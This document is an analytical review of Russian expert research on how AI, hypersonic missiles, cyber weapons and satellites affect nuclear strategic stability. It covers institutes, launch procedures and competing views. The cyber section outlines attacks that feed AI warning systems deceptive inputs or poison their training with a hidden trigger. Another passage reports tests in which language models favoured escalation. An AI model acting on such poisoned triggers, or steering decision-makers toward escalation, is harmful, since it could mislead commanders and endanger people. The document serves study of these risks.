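# Russian research on AI, emerging technologies and strategic stability

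## Strategic stability and the Russian institutes that study it

Strategic stability is a relationship between two nuclear powers in which neither has an incentive to strike first. American theorists worked out the idea in the 1950s, and Soviet and American negotiators later built arms treaties around it. A small community of Russian specialists, most of them state employees in Moscow, studies it. In recent years they have turned to AI, hypersonic missiles, cyber weapons and military space systems, which Russian authors often group as "disruptive technologies". They disagree about how far these technologies raise the risk of nuclear war. They also disagree about what "strategic stability" means, and an author's definition largely determines which technologies count as threats to it.

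### A narrow sense and a broad one

A *first strike* is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. *Retaliatory forces* are the weapons that would survive such an attack and could be used to respond. Bogdanov (2022), in *Стратегическая стабильность* ("Strategic stability"), credits the American analyst Albert Wohlstetter with explaining in 1959 that fear of a disarming attack pushes a government to attack first, while the prospect of crushing retaliation holds it back. The economist Thomas Schelling added that equality between arsenals matters little by itself, because both governments can still be tempted to attack if whoever attacks first disarms the other.

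In June 1990 the Soviet Union and the United States put this reasoning into a joint statement on future arms talks. They pledged to seek agreements that "improve survivability, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and set an appropriate relationship between offensive and defensive weapons (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990).

Survivability comes first because an attack that leaves the victim able to hit back gains nothing. The two governments also promised to reduce the number of warheads on each missile, because an attacker can use one or two warheads to destroy a missile in a silo that carries ten. Such a missile is both a threat and a tempting target. Defences matter because a missile shield too thin to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles left to a country that has already been hit, which makes striking first look more attractive to the shield's owner.

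Savelyev and Alexandria (2022) point out in *What Factors Affect Strategic Stability?* that neither government specified what it meant by an incentive in the statement. Most experts took it to mean one side's ability to disarm the other. On that reading, only offensive weapons, missile defence, air defence and anti-submarine warfare can upset stability.

Russian military researchers use a more practical formula. According to Bogdanov, they look for rough equality between the two sides' strategic forces in three situations: a first strike, a retaliatory strike after the attack has landed, and an *otvetno-vstrechny* strike, which strictly means a launch while the attack is still under way. Many writers use the term loosely for launch on warning, which causes confusion. The formula is convenient for calculation, but Bogdanov objects that nobody knows in advance how much of a force would survive,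 and that the formula on its own works poorly when there are more than two nuclear powers.

The broad sense of "strategic stability" developed after the Cold War in both the United States and Russia. It describes political and military relations in which the leading nuclear powers have no grounds for serious conflict. Bogdanov gives two reasons for the shift to this broader meaning. First, deep cuts in arsenals made global nuclear war seem remote and moved attention to regional wars, terrorism and proliferation. Second, Russia and the United States were no longer sure that they were enemies, and mutual assured destruction fits poorly with partnership.

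Russian diplomacy has adopted the broad sense of strategic stability. In 2016, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping signed a statement that called the deterrence-centred concept outdated and asked for a wider one, according to China Daily's *全球战略稳定(quánqiú zhànlüè wěndìng)* (2016). (Savelyev and Alexandria wrote six years later that Chinese officials do not use the term, which is hard to reconcile with Xi's signature.) By the time of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), the subject had grown to include alliance expansion, medium-range missiles near borders, American missile defence, weapons in orbit, commercial satellites, biological weapons and, in one short paragraph, military AI.

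Karaganov and Suslov (2019) give the most developed academic version of the concept in *Новое понимание и пути укрепления многосторонней стратегической стабильности* ("A new understanding of multilateral strategic stability and ways to strengthen it"). They define "multilateral strategic stability" as a state of relations in which nuclear powers can prevent any armed clash with one another, deliberate or accidental, nuclear or not. They argue that conventional, cyber and space weapons can now do strategic damage, so any clash might grow into a nuclear war, and that nobody can calculate a balance across so many kinds of weapon.

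Other Russian scholars resist the broad version of strategic stability. Savelyev (2023), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Strategic Stability, Missile Defense*, holds that the concept derives from nuclear deterrence and applies only to Russia and the United States. Bogdanov complains that the broad version is usually a set of wishes about how international relations should end up, rather than a list of measures that demonstrably keep deterrence stable. He quotes Alexei Arbatov, the best-known Russian advocate of nuclear arms control, who reversed Clausewitz by arguing that a big nuclear war would be the continuation of doctrine and of weapons' technical characteristics, not of foreign policy. In the same 2019 article for the Carnegie Endowment, Arbatov also complained that talk of space weapons, cyber threats and third countries had obscured the Russian-American nuclear relationship.

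The critics' narrow definition is more useful for studying technology. It lets researchers use evidence to judge whether a given system helps an attacker find and destroy retaliatory forces, or leads a government to launch in haste. Under the broad definition, almost any unfriendly use of a technology counts as destabilizing. But Karaganov and Suslov are right that a war could start by accident even while both arsenals remain fully survivable, and counting surviving warheads would not reveal that risk.

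### From alarm to launch order

*Early warning* consists of the satellites and radars that detect a missile attack and the centres that assess their signals. *Nuclear command and control* is the wider system of people, procedures, computers and communications that a state uses to manage its nuclear weapons and order their use. *Launch on warning* means firing nuclear missiles after early warning has detected an attack but before it lands. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2015), strategic missiles have a flight time of 15 to 30 minutes, which leaves minutes for a decision, and launch on warning is the riskiest option because a malfunction or a provocation could trigger it.

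The fullest recent account of the Russian procedure is that of Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. Pavel Podvig runs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, a long-standing source on the country's arsenal. He describes the system that Soviet designers built, and he thinks its basic operation has stayed the same, though details may have changed:

1. Satellites or radars raise an alarm, and the system grades it, for instance as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch.
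2. Officers at lower command centres may check the alarm before it reaches the command centre of the General Staff. The gravest alarms possibly go there automatically, with the checking done afterwards.
3. The duty officer sets up a conference call over a secure network called Kavkaz. Specialists believe that it must include the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
4. If those on the call agree, they use their terminals, the "nuclear suitcases", to send a *preliminary command*. In peacetime the forces physically cannot carry out a launch order, and this command makes it possible. It does not order a launch.
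5. The General Staff waits for proof of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on the country's territory. The leaders can then order a launch, or decide against one.

If an attack kills the leaders between the preliminary command and the explosions, a reserve command post can issue the order, provided its crew has confirmed the explosions and the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's main post. One channel for the order is Perimeter, a set of command missiles that transmit it directly to the silos. Soviet officials in the 1980s discussed a version that would fire automatically, but according to the documents Podvig cites, the idea lacked support among the leaders and the system never operated that way.

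Part of this chain went into action in January 1995, when Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile from an American submarine. According to *Strategic Command and Control*, from the Federation of American Scientists, the operators alerted a general on duty, who passed the alert to the highest level.

Soviet planners considered launch on warning but chose to wait, because they had no radars far enough forward to give them time to decide, and satellites did little to change that. They could also wait because they could still retaliate after an attack. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which the military expected only about 15 percent of mobile launchers to survive an attack, but estimated that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

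It is unclear whether Russia would still wait. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig accepts that these clauses point to the possibility of launch on warning, but he suspects that they may serve mainly to keep an attacker uncertain.

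### Who does the research

Most Russian writing on these questions comes from a handful of bodies.

| Body | Founded | Who pays | Authors on this subject | Main journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMEMO, the Academy of Sciences' institute of world economy and international relations | 1956 | State budget | Alexei Arbatov, Konstantin Bogdanov, Natalia Romashkina, Alexander Savelyev, Dmitry Stefanovich | *World Economy and International Relations* |
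| MGIMO, the Foreign Ministry's university | 1944 | State budget, fees | Alexander Nikitin, Alexei Podberezkin, Andrei Zagorsky | *Vestnik MGIMO-Universiteta* |
| Diplomatic Academy of the Foreign Ministry | 1934 | State budget, fees | Vadim Kozyulin, Vladimir Orlov | The academy's own *Vestnik* |
| PIR Center | 1994 | Grants, consulting | Vladimir Orlov | *Yaderny Kontrol*, later *Security Index* |
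| Russian International Affairs Council | 2010, by presidential order | Federal subsidy, partners | Authors from the other institutes | None; publishes on its website |
| Higher School of Economics, with the Council on Foreign and Defence Policy | Both 1992 | The government (university); the council is a non-governmental association | Sergei Karaganov, Dmitry Suslov | *Russia in Global Affairs* |
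| Defence Ministry institutes, chiefly the 4th Central Research Institute | 1946 | Defence budget | Vladimir Dvorkin, its former head, later at IMEMO | *Military Thought* |

IMEMO matters most for nuclear questions. It succeeded an institute headed by the economist Eugen Varga, which existed from 1925 to 1948, according to Math-Net.Ru, and it now has 375 researchers. According to its profile at On Think Tanks, a site about policy institutes, IMEMO consults for Russian administrative and executive bodies and takes an independent and uncommitted position, two claims that are a little hard to reconcile. Its ties to officials are public. Diplomats, legislators and law enforcement officials attended its seventieth anniversary session in April 2026. Two days earlier, its Center for International Security held a workshop on Russian priorities for the coming review conference of the Non-Proliferation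 Treaty.

The same people appear at several institutions. Arbatov graduated from MGIMO, rose through IMEMO and sat in the Duma from 1994 to 2003 as deputy chairman of its defence committee, according to the Russian International Affairs Council's *Aleksey Arbatov*. Orlov, who founded the PIR Center, also headed a centre at the Diplomatic Academy, according to the World Economic Forum's *Vladimir Orlov*. IMEMO and MGIMO jointly produce an annual volume edited by Arbatov. The latest, *Strategic Review 2025* (Bogdanov, Dobreva and colleagues, 2026), includes a chapter on AI in military affairs by Romashkina and Stefanovich. MGIMO supported the volume with development money from the "Priority-2030" university programme, and the publisher printed 300 copies, in Russian and English.

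MGIMO's own journal gives more room to the broad sense. It published Podberezkin and Zhukov's *Russia's Strategic Deterrence and Defense Against Potential Means and Methods* (2019), which traced how Russian military and political thinkers had expanded the term. But the journals do not divide strictly by camp. *Russia in Global Affairs*, which grew out of Karaganov's circle, published Savelyev's defence of the narrow sense.

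The PIR Center, by contrast, began as a private organisation with foreign money. The American foundation NTI (2008) announced a grant to it for joint work on reducing reliance on nuclear weapons. Carnegie Corporation's *Can a New Generation of Experts Restore Nuclear Security?* (2019) describes it as the first place in Russia where specialists discussed nuclear security openly after the Cold War. Its stated aims now include "defending Russia's national interests at the international level".

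### How they work

Nearly all the civilian work relies on open sources. *Strategic stability at 30+ years*, a typical example, bases its conclusions on a review of official doctrine and statements, arms control treaties, trends in the armed forces and the academic literature. This method suits arguments about policy but is much weaker on technical questions, such as how a warning algorithm behaves under attack, because the data needed to answer them are secret.

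For the 2019 report, one of Karaganov's "situational analyses", independent and government specialists met at the Foreign Ministry on 21 May that year, with support from the ministry and the Duma's international affairs committee. Karaganov and Suslov describe a split between participants who wanted to continue Cold War arms control and those who wanted to rethink it, and they mark the disagreements in the text. The conclusions are Karaganov and Suslov's own, so it would be a mistake to cite the report as the view of all the participants.

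Savelyev and Alexandria gathered opinion more systematically, by sending a questionnaire to Russian specialists. They promised anonymity, and none of the specialists knew who else was taking part. Twenty replied, of whom at least a third had taken part in arms control negotiations and four were generals. They named 127 factors affecting strategic stability, which the researchers grouped into twenty. Space weapons came up most often (90 percent of respondents), followed by precision weapons, including hypersonic ones (85 percent), and then missile defence and cyber weapons (80 percent each). AI is not among the six factors that at least half of the experts named. The sample is small and the researchers picked the experts for their standing, so the survey shows what established figures thought shortly before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but little about what anyone else thought.

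Military institutes study strategic stability with two kinds of mathematical model. One tracks the strategic balance over time. The other simulates exchanges of massive strikes under different assumptions and estimates what survives, though it cannot easily account for political panic or a misread signal. Bogdanov, an engineer by training, writes that mathematical work on strategic stability has not got beyond these two kinds of model because the processes are too complex and too many different kinds of factors affect the outcome.

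Talks with foreign experts used to serve as a check on this research. In July 2019, Karaganov and Suslov took a draft of their report to a closed meeting with American specialists in Helsinki. The meeting was part of a working group of the Higher School of Economics and Harvard, with funding from the Valdai Club in Moscow and the Carnegie Corporation of New York. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) already warned that year that the Russian and American militaries had lost contact and that distrust was raising the risk of accidental war.

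### What limits the work

Secrecy is the first constraint on this research. Podvig writes that the Soviet record of accidents is fragmentary and that hardly any documents exist, so historians depend on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Nobody outside the system knows for certain who must join the conference call, or how much freedom the crew of the reserve command post has. Russian academics who write about AI in nuclear command therefore often reason from Soviet-era designs and foreign literature.

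Dependence on the state is harder to measure, but it has not produced uniform opinions, at least where the experts could speak anonymously. People close to the state evidently held views that differed from its official line. The Russian government had long treated American missile defence as a grave danger, and in their 2016 statement Russia and China "strongly" opposed its deployment in Europe and Asia (United Nations, 2016). Yet none of Savelyev and Alexandria's respondents ranked missile defence as the main factor, and none insisted on restoring the 1972 treaty's strict limits on it. Only one of the respondents' 113 recommendations was a military-technical response to another country's actions.

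It is harder to say this under one's own name, and the pressure on researchers began before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In September 2014 the Justice Ministry put the PIR Center on its list of "foreign agents", saying that it took foreign money and engaged in political activity, as reported in The Moscow Times' *Justice Ministry Adds Nuclear Research Center to 'Foreign Agents' List* (2014). In March 2022, after the invasion, parliament made it a crime to spread "false information" about the armed forces. In April the Justice Ministry forced the closure of the Carnegie Moscow Center, which had published Arbatov and other arms control specialists. Since December 2022 the authorities have been able to label someone a foreign agent for being under "foreign influence", even if that person received no foreign money.

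Some caution is visible in the published work. Bogdanov and colleagues write of "the Ukrainian crisis", and their introduction blames Washington for the collapse of the treaty on medium-range missiles. But it also concedes that people in Russia, as well as in the United States, would like to abandon the ban on nuclear testing, so criticism survives in a mild and balanced form. Readers cannot know what specialists now leave out altogether, which is a reason to treat agreement among them after 2022 as weaker evidence than agreement before it.

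### What the recent literature covers

A review in the online journal *Perspektivy* shows some of the wider Russian discussion of AI, beyond arms control specialists. Shtrykova and Fyodorov (2026), in *Искусственный интеллект как фактор трансформации международных отношений* ("Artificial intelligence as a factor in the transformation of international relations"), surveyed Russian and foreign expert publications for the research centre of the Foundation for Historical Perspective. They write that AI helps officials in diplomacy sort documents, model crises and prepare for negotiations. They also report tests for bias by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, whose researchers put 400 foreign policy scenarios to several language models and found some of them prone to escalation. The models recommended forceful action to the United States, Britain and France more readily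 than to Russia or China.

In discussing military use, they draw on a 2020 study in which RAND, the American research corporation, raised concerns about error, a greater likelihood of war and excessive trust in machines. On the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, they cite two Russian experts, Smirnov and Kokhtyulina, who credit AI with cutting strike planning from weeks to hours and raising accuracy by 30 to 50 percent. The longest part is about power and sovereignty: the American-Chinese race, the dependence of poorer countries on foreign systems, and what Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova calls AI neocolonialism.

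Only three of the nineteen works in the bibliography are in Russian. One is a news agency report and another is Zakharova's newspaper article, so Smirnov and Kokhtyulina's work is the only Russian expert analysis in a review of "domestic and foreign" expertise. Nuclear forces do not come up as a subject. Nineteen works cannot represent a whole literature, and the reviewers were interested in international relations generally. The omission is still notable, because in the same year Bogdanov and colleagues were recommending talks between governments on the limits of AI in the control of strategic nuclear forces. Most Russian work on that question comes from IMEMO's specialists and the military journals, whose contributors tend to see AI differently from their civilian colleagues.

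## The view that a technology's effect depends on how it is used

Specialists at IMEMO tend to hold that no new technology is stabilizing or destabilizing in itself. The same missile or algorithm can remove a reason to strike first in one situation and create one in another. Dmitry Stefanovich, a research fellow at the institute's Center for International Security, develops this view most fully in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (2025). He gives two reasons why nobody can permanently label a technology as one or the other. Much depends on the scenario in which a country uses it. Almost any new weapon also provokes a countermove, so its eventual effect depends partly on the other side's response.

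He judges these effects by the narrow definition of strategic stability, which concerns first strikes. He concedes that this definition leaves out fighting below the nuclear threshold, where he thinks disruptive technologies offer more and more possibilities.

### Support, combat and universal technologies

Stefanovich sorts the technologies by the job they do in a military force.

| Group | Examples | What they do |
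|---|---|---|
| Support | Supercomputers, quantum technologies, satellites (including very large constellations) | Maintain warheads without test explosions, replace some weapons tests with simulations, forecast weather for operations, find targets |
| Combat | Scramjets (engines for sustained hypersonic flight) and other new missile engines, guided re-entry vehicles | Make missiles faster, more manoeuvrable and harder to intercept |
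| Universal | Machine learning for large data sets, AI in logistics, heat-resistant materials, new propellants | Speed up intelligence analysis, cut maintenance costs, and eventually guide autonomous weapons |

The groups are not ranked by danger. Supercomputers help nuclear powers keep their moratorium on testing, but Romashkina, Markov and Stefanovich (2023), in *Information Technologies and International Security*, warn that a country falling behind in supercomputing might start a conflict before the gap grew, or that the leader might attack to make its advantage permanent. This is far-fetched for supercomputers alone, but it is typical of the institute to reason from what each government expects the other to do with a technology.

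Stefanovich therefore treats the *perceived* scale of a threat as crucial to whether a technology is stabilizing. His example is missile defence. The United States developed and deployed it without limits, Russia responded with new vehicles for delivering nuclear warheads, and the United States then cited those vehicles to justify work on its own arsenal. This is a better example of an arms race than of destabilization in his sense, because two countries can build up new weapons while both stay able to retaliate.

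### Hypersonic missiles

Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Long-range ballistic missiles already fly that fast, but hypersonic missiles can also manoeuvre on the way, and some types fly lower, which hides them from ground radars for longer. Stefanovich names four Russian examples: the Avangard glide vehicle, the Zircon cruise missile, the air-launched Kinzhal and the intermediate-range Oreshnik. He adds that prestige drives many countries' programmes, and that North Korea, Iran and the Houthis in Yemen apparently use the word "hypersonic" partly for status.

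*Nuclear Weapons*, a PIR Center chapter from late 2025, gives the clearest account of hypersonic missiles' double effect. Its author cites one of Stefanovich's earlier chapters as his own, so he is evidently Stefanovich again, and the chapter is not independent support for the IMEMO view. Hypersonic missiles make it easier to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces. They leave less time to detect the attack, decide what to do and move mobile launchers, and a government that fears this may launch early or build more weapons. But they also get through missile defences, and a country that is sure its surviving missiles will arrive has less reason to launch in a hurry.

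The number of warheads a country can land in retaliation is roughly the number of its missiles, times the share that survives a first strike, times the share of those that gets through the attacker's defences. If a hypothetical country has 400 single-warhead missiles, a tenth survive and defences stop half of those, 20 warheads arrive. With gliders that get through nine times out of ten, 36 arrive. But if the attacker also buys hypersonic missiles, and only a twentieth of the force now survives, the number falls to 18, slightly below the original 20.

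Hypersonic missiles help protect a country's ability to retaliate only to the extent that its opponent has effective missile defenses. They can also weaken the opponent's ability to retaliate, but only as far as they can reach and destroy its forces. Stefanovich shows both effects in a diagram but does not estimate their size.

He sees two further benefits. If each target takes fewer missiles, countries might accept smaller arsenals, although he suspects that hypersonic parity would be a condition of any new agreement. Commanders could also hit important targets with non-nuclear hypersonic missiles, which could delay nuclear use in a war. His IMEMO colleague Pavel Karasev reached nearly the opposite conclusion about such conventional weapons. Karasev's *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability* (2020) suggests that an attack with precise, AI-equipped hypersonic missiles might give the victim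 an incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Both can be right, because a strike on a bridge could delay nuclear use even if a strike on a missile base may look like the start of a disarming attack.

### AI in weapons and in command posts

Stefanovich divides military AI into onboard systems, which steer or aim a weapon, and decision-support systems, which sort information or propose options for a commander, who makes the decision. The two can overlap, especially in drone swarms.

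Stefanovich described the nuclear uses of both in an earlier article for the Russian International Affairs Council. Hypersonic gliders are very hard to steer remotely, so he expects them to need intelligent onboard guidance. AI could also control decoys and vary a missile's path at random. All of these uses would help a retaliatory strike reach its targets. But he also mentions software that recognises targets in images, locates their weak points and allocates warheads among them, which would be at least as useful for a first strike.

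Decision-support systems have a similar double effect. In early warning, they could estimate an attack's size, source and likely purpose. Once an attack was under way, they could help move forces out of its path and plan the response. In the PIR Center chapter, Stefanovich counts better warning and command as stabilizing because they make retaliation certain. He contrasts these with AI that finds nuclear forces for an attacker, helps disable missiles before launch, or helps interceptors distinguish warheads from decoys. He points out that some of these effects exclude one another. For example, retaliation cannot be certain if the other side's interceptors reliably stop it.

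Karasev argues that AI's effect on stability depends partly on how a country plans to use its nuclear weapons. If autonomous sea drones could find submarines, a force that relied on hiding would become vulnerable, and the temptation to strike first would grow. If a country launches on warning, better analysis of sensor data by AI makes a mistaken launch less likely. Karasev assumes that Russia launches on warning. Podvig is less sure, and if Russia would wait instead, this benefit is smaller than Karasev suggests.

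Stefanovich is more worried about officers who stop thinking for themselves than about a machine that launches missiles on its own. People could still assess the situation and approve decisions at every step, but base all their views on the software's conclusions. An enemy who corrupted the software's input data would then corrupt the officers' judgement too. In 2025 he gave Israel's Lavender software as an example of people approving what a machine suggests, though he also called American proposals for human control over nuclear weapons "rather cynical".

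There is little evidence about actual Russian systems. Stefanovich found a 2015 model for automating the supply of mobile missile units and a neural network, described in 2018, that predicts how long missile components will last. The network's developers had tested it on air conditioners. Neither system is involved in launch decisions. Karasev concedes that no one has yet accumulated experience with new technologies in nuclear command, and that any assessment of their impact "can only be hypothetical".

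### Satellites

Satellites warn of missile launches, carry orders and locate targets, often for nuclear and conventional forces at once, which specialists call entanglement. Stefanovich lists the systems now joining them in orbit: large constellations whose images AI can analyse, spacecraft that can approach other spacecraft, lasers and jammers, and nuclear-powered craft. Some anti-satellite weapons destroy their target, while others temporarily blind it or cut its communications.

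Stefanovich is optimistic because the great powers depend on space more than anyone else and so might agree not to attack certain parts of its infrastructure. He makes an exception for direct conflict between them, when space would be "far from the main concern". That exception weakens his case, because the first hours of a direct conflict are when an attack on warning satellites would be most likely to start a nuclear war. An agreement that lapsed then would mostly protect satellites that nobody was about to attack. The spread of small satellites and quick replacement launches, which he also describes, may do more good, because an attacker gains less from destroying a satellite if the owner has hundreds of others.

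His colleague Natalia Romashkina, who heads IMEMO's work on information security, is much less even-handed. In *Спутниковые системы США* ("US satellite systems"), Romashkina (2024) counts about 6,000 satellites in orbit in 2022, of which 63 percent belonged to the United States, 10 percent to China and about 3 percent to Russia. She quotes Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, as saying that more than 70 military and 200 civilian satellites were locating Russian units in Ukraine. The Ukrainian army also uses several thousand terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's commercial network, to fly drones, receive intelligence and communicate. She leaves open whether formally neutral countries that pass on such data have joined the fighting, and whether this counts as a use of force under the UN Charter, but she calls the American use of satellites "destabilizing".

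Her first point, that satellite images help Ukraine to hit Russian troops, is about the conventional war. Only her second point, that interference with early-warning satellites raises the risk of a mistaken missile launch, concerns strategic stability in the narrow sense. She does not show that the first leads to the second.

Stefanovich and his IMEMO colleague Yermakov (2024) have also examined how private space firms have become involved in American military activity and what this may mean for international security. Whitman Cobb, who teaches at the US Air Force's Air University, has a respectable argument that such firms make war in space less likely, because commercial satellites put military, economic, diplomatic and informational restraints on open conflict there. She admits that the war in Ukraine may appear to refute her.

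### From cyber attack to nuclear launch

Karasev and Romashkina both describe how a cyber attack could end in nuclear use. Karasev's main path starts with an intrusion and ends with a deceived operator:

1. An attacker gets into a nuclear command or warning system, even one with no connection to the internet. An insider can do it, or an infected storage device, or a hidden flaw that someone has planted in a component during manufacture or repair. Attackers reached Iran's isolated nuclear facilities in this way with the Stuxnet program.
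2. The attacker changes or replaces the data that reach the operator. If AI processes the data, the attacker can instead feed it specially prepared inputs that it will misread, or corrupt its training so that a particular pattern later triggers a particular response.
3. The operator misjudges the situation and acts on the mistake. Under launch on warning there is little time to check.

Karasev thinks old, custom-built systems are hard to attack because outsiders know little about their hardware and software. Modernization is weakening this protection in both countries. The Russian Defence Ministry planned to move the Strategic Missile Forces entirely to digital communications by 2020.

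Karasev also describes a path to conflict that doesn't involve nuclear weapons systems. During a crisis, someone attacks a dam or a nuclear power station under a "false flag", making it look like another country's work. Nobody can trace the attack quickly and reliably, so the victim retaliates against the wrong country. Karasev blames Western governments for making this worse by publicly naming culprits without evidence. His criticism of haste is fair, but a government that never named anyone could not deter such attacks either.

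Romashkina focuses on the "erroneous authorized launch", a launch that the legitimate leaders order based on false information. Her 2023 monograph lists three routes an attacker could use: false reports from early warning systems, intrusions into communications at the missile forces' command posts, and intrusions into the nuclear command and control system itself. In her second mechanism, jamming and intrusions make leaders doubt their communications, so they can no longer signal reliably to the other side or look for alternatives to force. This shortens the "escalation ladder", the series of steps between a crisis and a nuclear war, and may tempt one side to try to win before the other can retaliate.

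Romashkina's estimate of the danger has varied. *Strategic Instability in the ICT Era* (Romashkina 2019) called the influence of information technology on nuclear decisions the most serious threat in existence, "not in theory but in fact". By 2023 she was calling false information the most serious threat, "though still unlikely". The later wording fits the evidence better, because neither she nor Karasev gives a case of a cyber attack reaching a nuclear command system and distorting a warning.

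Karasev and Romashkina also differ over the closest thing to a precedent. In 2018 the security company Symantec reported intrusions into systems that control satellites. Karasev writes that these suggested the attackers might have wanted to disrupt spacecraft as well as spy. Romashkina writes that the attackers interfered with an American military satellite and acquired the ability to change its orbit. The headline of the news report she cites refers to satellite operators in the United States and Asia, which is closer to Karasev's account.

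If the General Staff still waits for nuclear explosions, as in Podvig's account of the Russian launch procedure, a false alarm is not enough for a launch, because no hacker can fake an explosion. Both paths therefore lead to a launch only if Russia has moved to launch on warning or its leaders panic. Panic is easier to imagine if they already suspect that someone has broken into their communications.

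Stefanovich discusses the same subject more calmly in his part of the monograph. He points out that a program planted for spying can later carry a destructive payload, so a government that finds one in its nuclear networks cannot know whether it is meant for spying or sabotage. The government may respond as if to an attack, possibly outside cyberspace. A country that fears losing its central command might also give lower commanders authority to launch, which increases the chances of a mistake. Yet he also sees a stabilizing effect, because awareness of the risk pushes governments to protect their networks. This effect depends on defences improving faster than attacks, and he offers no evidence that they do.

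### What they propose

Most of Stefanovich's remedies address perceptions of threat, which makes sense if those perceptions do so much to determine a technology's effect. He doubts that countries will soon agree on universal rules, so he suggests that each country declare on its own which uses of a technology it accepts and which would always lead to rapid escalation. His examples are the pledges by Russia and other countries not to be the first to place weapons in space, and the American initiative on responsible military use of AI. He calls such solutions "far from ideal" but possibly good enough as first steps.

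He also wants governments to be more open about the chain of decisions between an operator and a weapon, and about how officers use decision-support systems, for instance in early warning. While official talks are stalled, experts could unofficially draw up shared glossaries of terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "directed energy weapons". The UN Institute for Disarmament Research has already published such a lexicon for space security.

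In the monograph, Karasev suggests that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty could jointly state that they understand the consequences of interfering with nuclear command and control and wish to avoid anything that looks like it. They could also promise to explain the purpose of any weapon that another of the five found threatening. He would start with cyber attacks by third parties on Russian and American nuclear command systems and missile defences, because Moscow and Washington have the same interest there. He notes that the two presidents issued a joint statement on confidence-building in this field in 2013, even though there was no agreed terminology or multilateral treaty.

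Romashkina's proposals have changed the most. In a 2019 article, she wanted Russia, the United States and China to agree on how they would respond to a cyber attack on nuclear forces, and then to negotiate bans on attacking certain targets. In a 2024 article, she recommended more Russian satellites, stronger military units for information security, and closer cooperation in space with China and Russia's allies. Russia invaded Ukraine between the two articles, and by her account the United States then withdrew from the cyber agreements of 2021.

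Arbatov, who wrote the foreword to the 2023 monograph, considers it "hardly realistic" to expect specific agreements limiting hostile uses of information technology in the foreseeable future. He also warns that giving up nuclear arms control would rule out cooperation on cyber weapons altogether. A group of unofficial experts nevertheless worked through possible crises for NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) and drew up steps that Russia and the United States could take jointly or in parallel.

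Glossaries and explanations can correct a mistaken fear of another country's intentions, but they help less when the fear is justified. For example, if a missile can destroy a command post within minutes, knowing exactly what its owner means by "hypersonic" does not reduce the danger.

### Does "it depends" predict anything?

By itself, this view is consistent with any outcome, whether hypersonic missiles calm a crisis or start a war. It becomes useful when an author states in advance which conditions would lead to each outcome.

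Karasev's account is the most useful for predicting a technology's effect. It implies that a breakthrough in tracking submarines would make a crisis more dangerous, whereas better warning software would make one safer for a country that launches on warning. Stefanovich more often lists both stabilizing and destabilizing effects without predicting which will occur. His claim about perception is even harder to test, because governments have reasons to exaggerate how threatened they feel, and analysts can always find an official statement that confirms the claim.

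In an American paper, Schneider (2026) takes a much more precise conditional view, arguing that a network's structure determines what a cyber attack on it can achieve. The danger is deliberate nuclear escalation if a command network depends on a few highly centralized nodes, and unintended escalation if it is complex and entangled with conventional systems. Someone who knew the structure of a country's network could therefore predict which risk to expect, although outsiders seldom know it.

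Stefanovich does make one forecast. In the PIR Center chapter, he writes that without proper communication between the great powers, destabilizing effects are more likely than stabilizing ones. Events since 2022 provide a rough test of this. Communication collapsed, and Ukrainian drones attacked Russian heavy bombers and early-warning radars, whose loss could weaken Russia's ability to retaliate, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Stefanovich concludes that escalation is not automatic and that the use of force has stayed "somewhat measured".

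That record should lower confidence in the faster routes to nuclear war, including Romashkina's shortened escalation ladder, but it does not refute them. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so its drones could hardly be the start of a disarming strike unless Moscow mistook them for an American one. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 American roundtable, reports that the US government has acknowledged cyber operations against Iran in 2025 and Venezuela in January 2026. Those operations are also limited as evidence, because neither country could have responded with nuclear weapons.

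### Russian and American weapons by the same standard

Romashkina judges American and Russian satellites by different standards. In her 2024 article, she describes American satellites as a threat to stability and a larger Russian constellation as part of the solution. She writes that NATO countries are misusing space in the war, but does not mention the invasion as a cause. *Strategic Stability in Outer Space After Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2023), from the American research organisation CNA, describes the invasion itself as a significant factor in the growing danger in space. The war's first big cyber attack on a satellite network also hit Ukraine's side, knocking modems offline across Ukraine and Central Europe hours before Russian troops crossed the border, according to CSIS's *Extending the Battlespace to Space*. In October 2022 a Russian official warned that commercial satellites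 could become legitimate targets, as discussed in CSIS's *Russia Threatens to Target Commercial Satellites*.

Stefanovich is fairer, but his 2025 article is biased in the same direction. He quotes the US Space Force on its need to strike enemy spacecraft but does not mention Russian anti-satellite weapons. Yet Stein (2026), in *Taking LEO Off the Board*, finds that Russia, like the Soviet Union before it, sees destroying American satellites as part of the opening salvo of a nuclear war. Thornton and Miron of King's College London, who work mainly from Russian sources, write that Russian anti-satellite weapons can target the satellites that guide NATO's long-range nuclear missiles. By Stefanovich's own criterion, a weapon that weakens the other side's ability to retaliate is destabilizing.

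He writes that Russia's development of hypersonic missiles has so far had "more of a stabilizing effect", but that a future in which the United States has many more of them than Russia could further destabilize relations. One can defend this distinction because the United States is planning a large missile shield, Golden Dome. Russian gliders that penetrate the shield would mainly restore Russia's ability to retaliate, whereas American hypersonic missiles combined with the shield could reduce both the number of Russian missiles that survive an American strike and the number that get through.

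This argument holds for Avangard, which flies on an intercontinental missile. It is weak for Kinzhal, Zircon and Oreshnik, whose shorter ranges make them more useful against bases and command posts in and around Europe. Stefanovich draws the same conclusion about all four, citing one source and giving no reasons.

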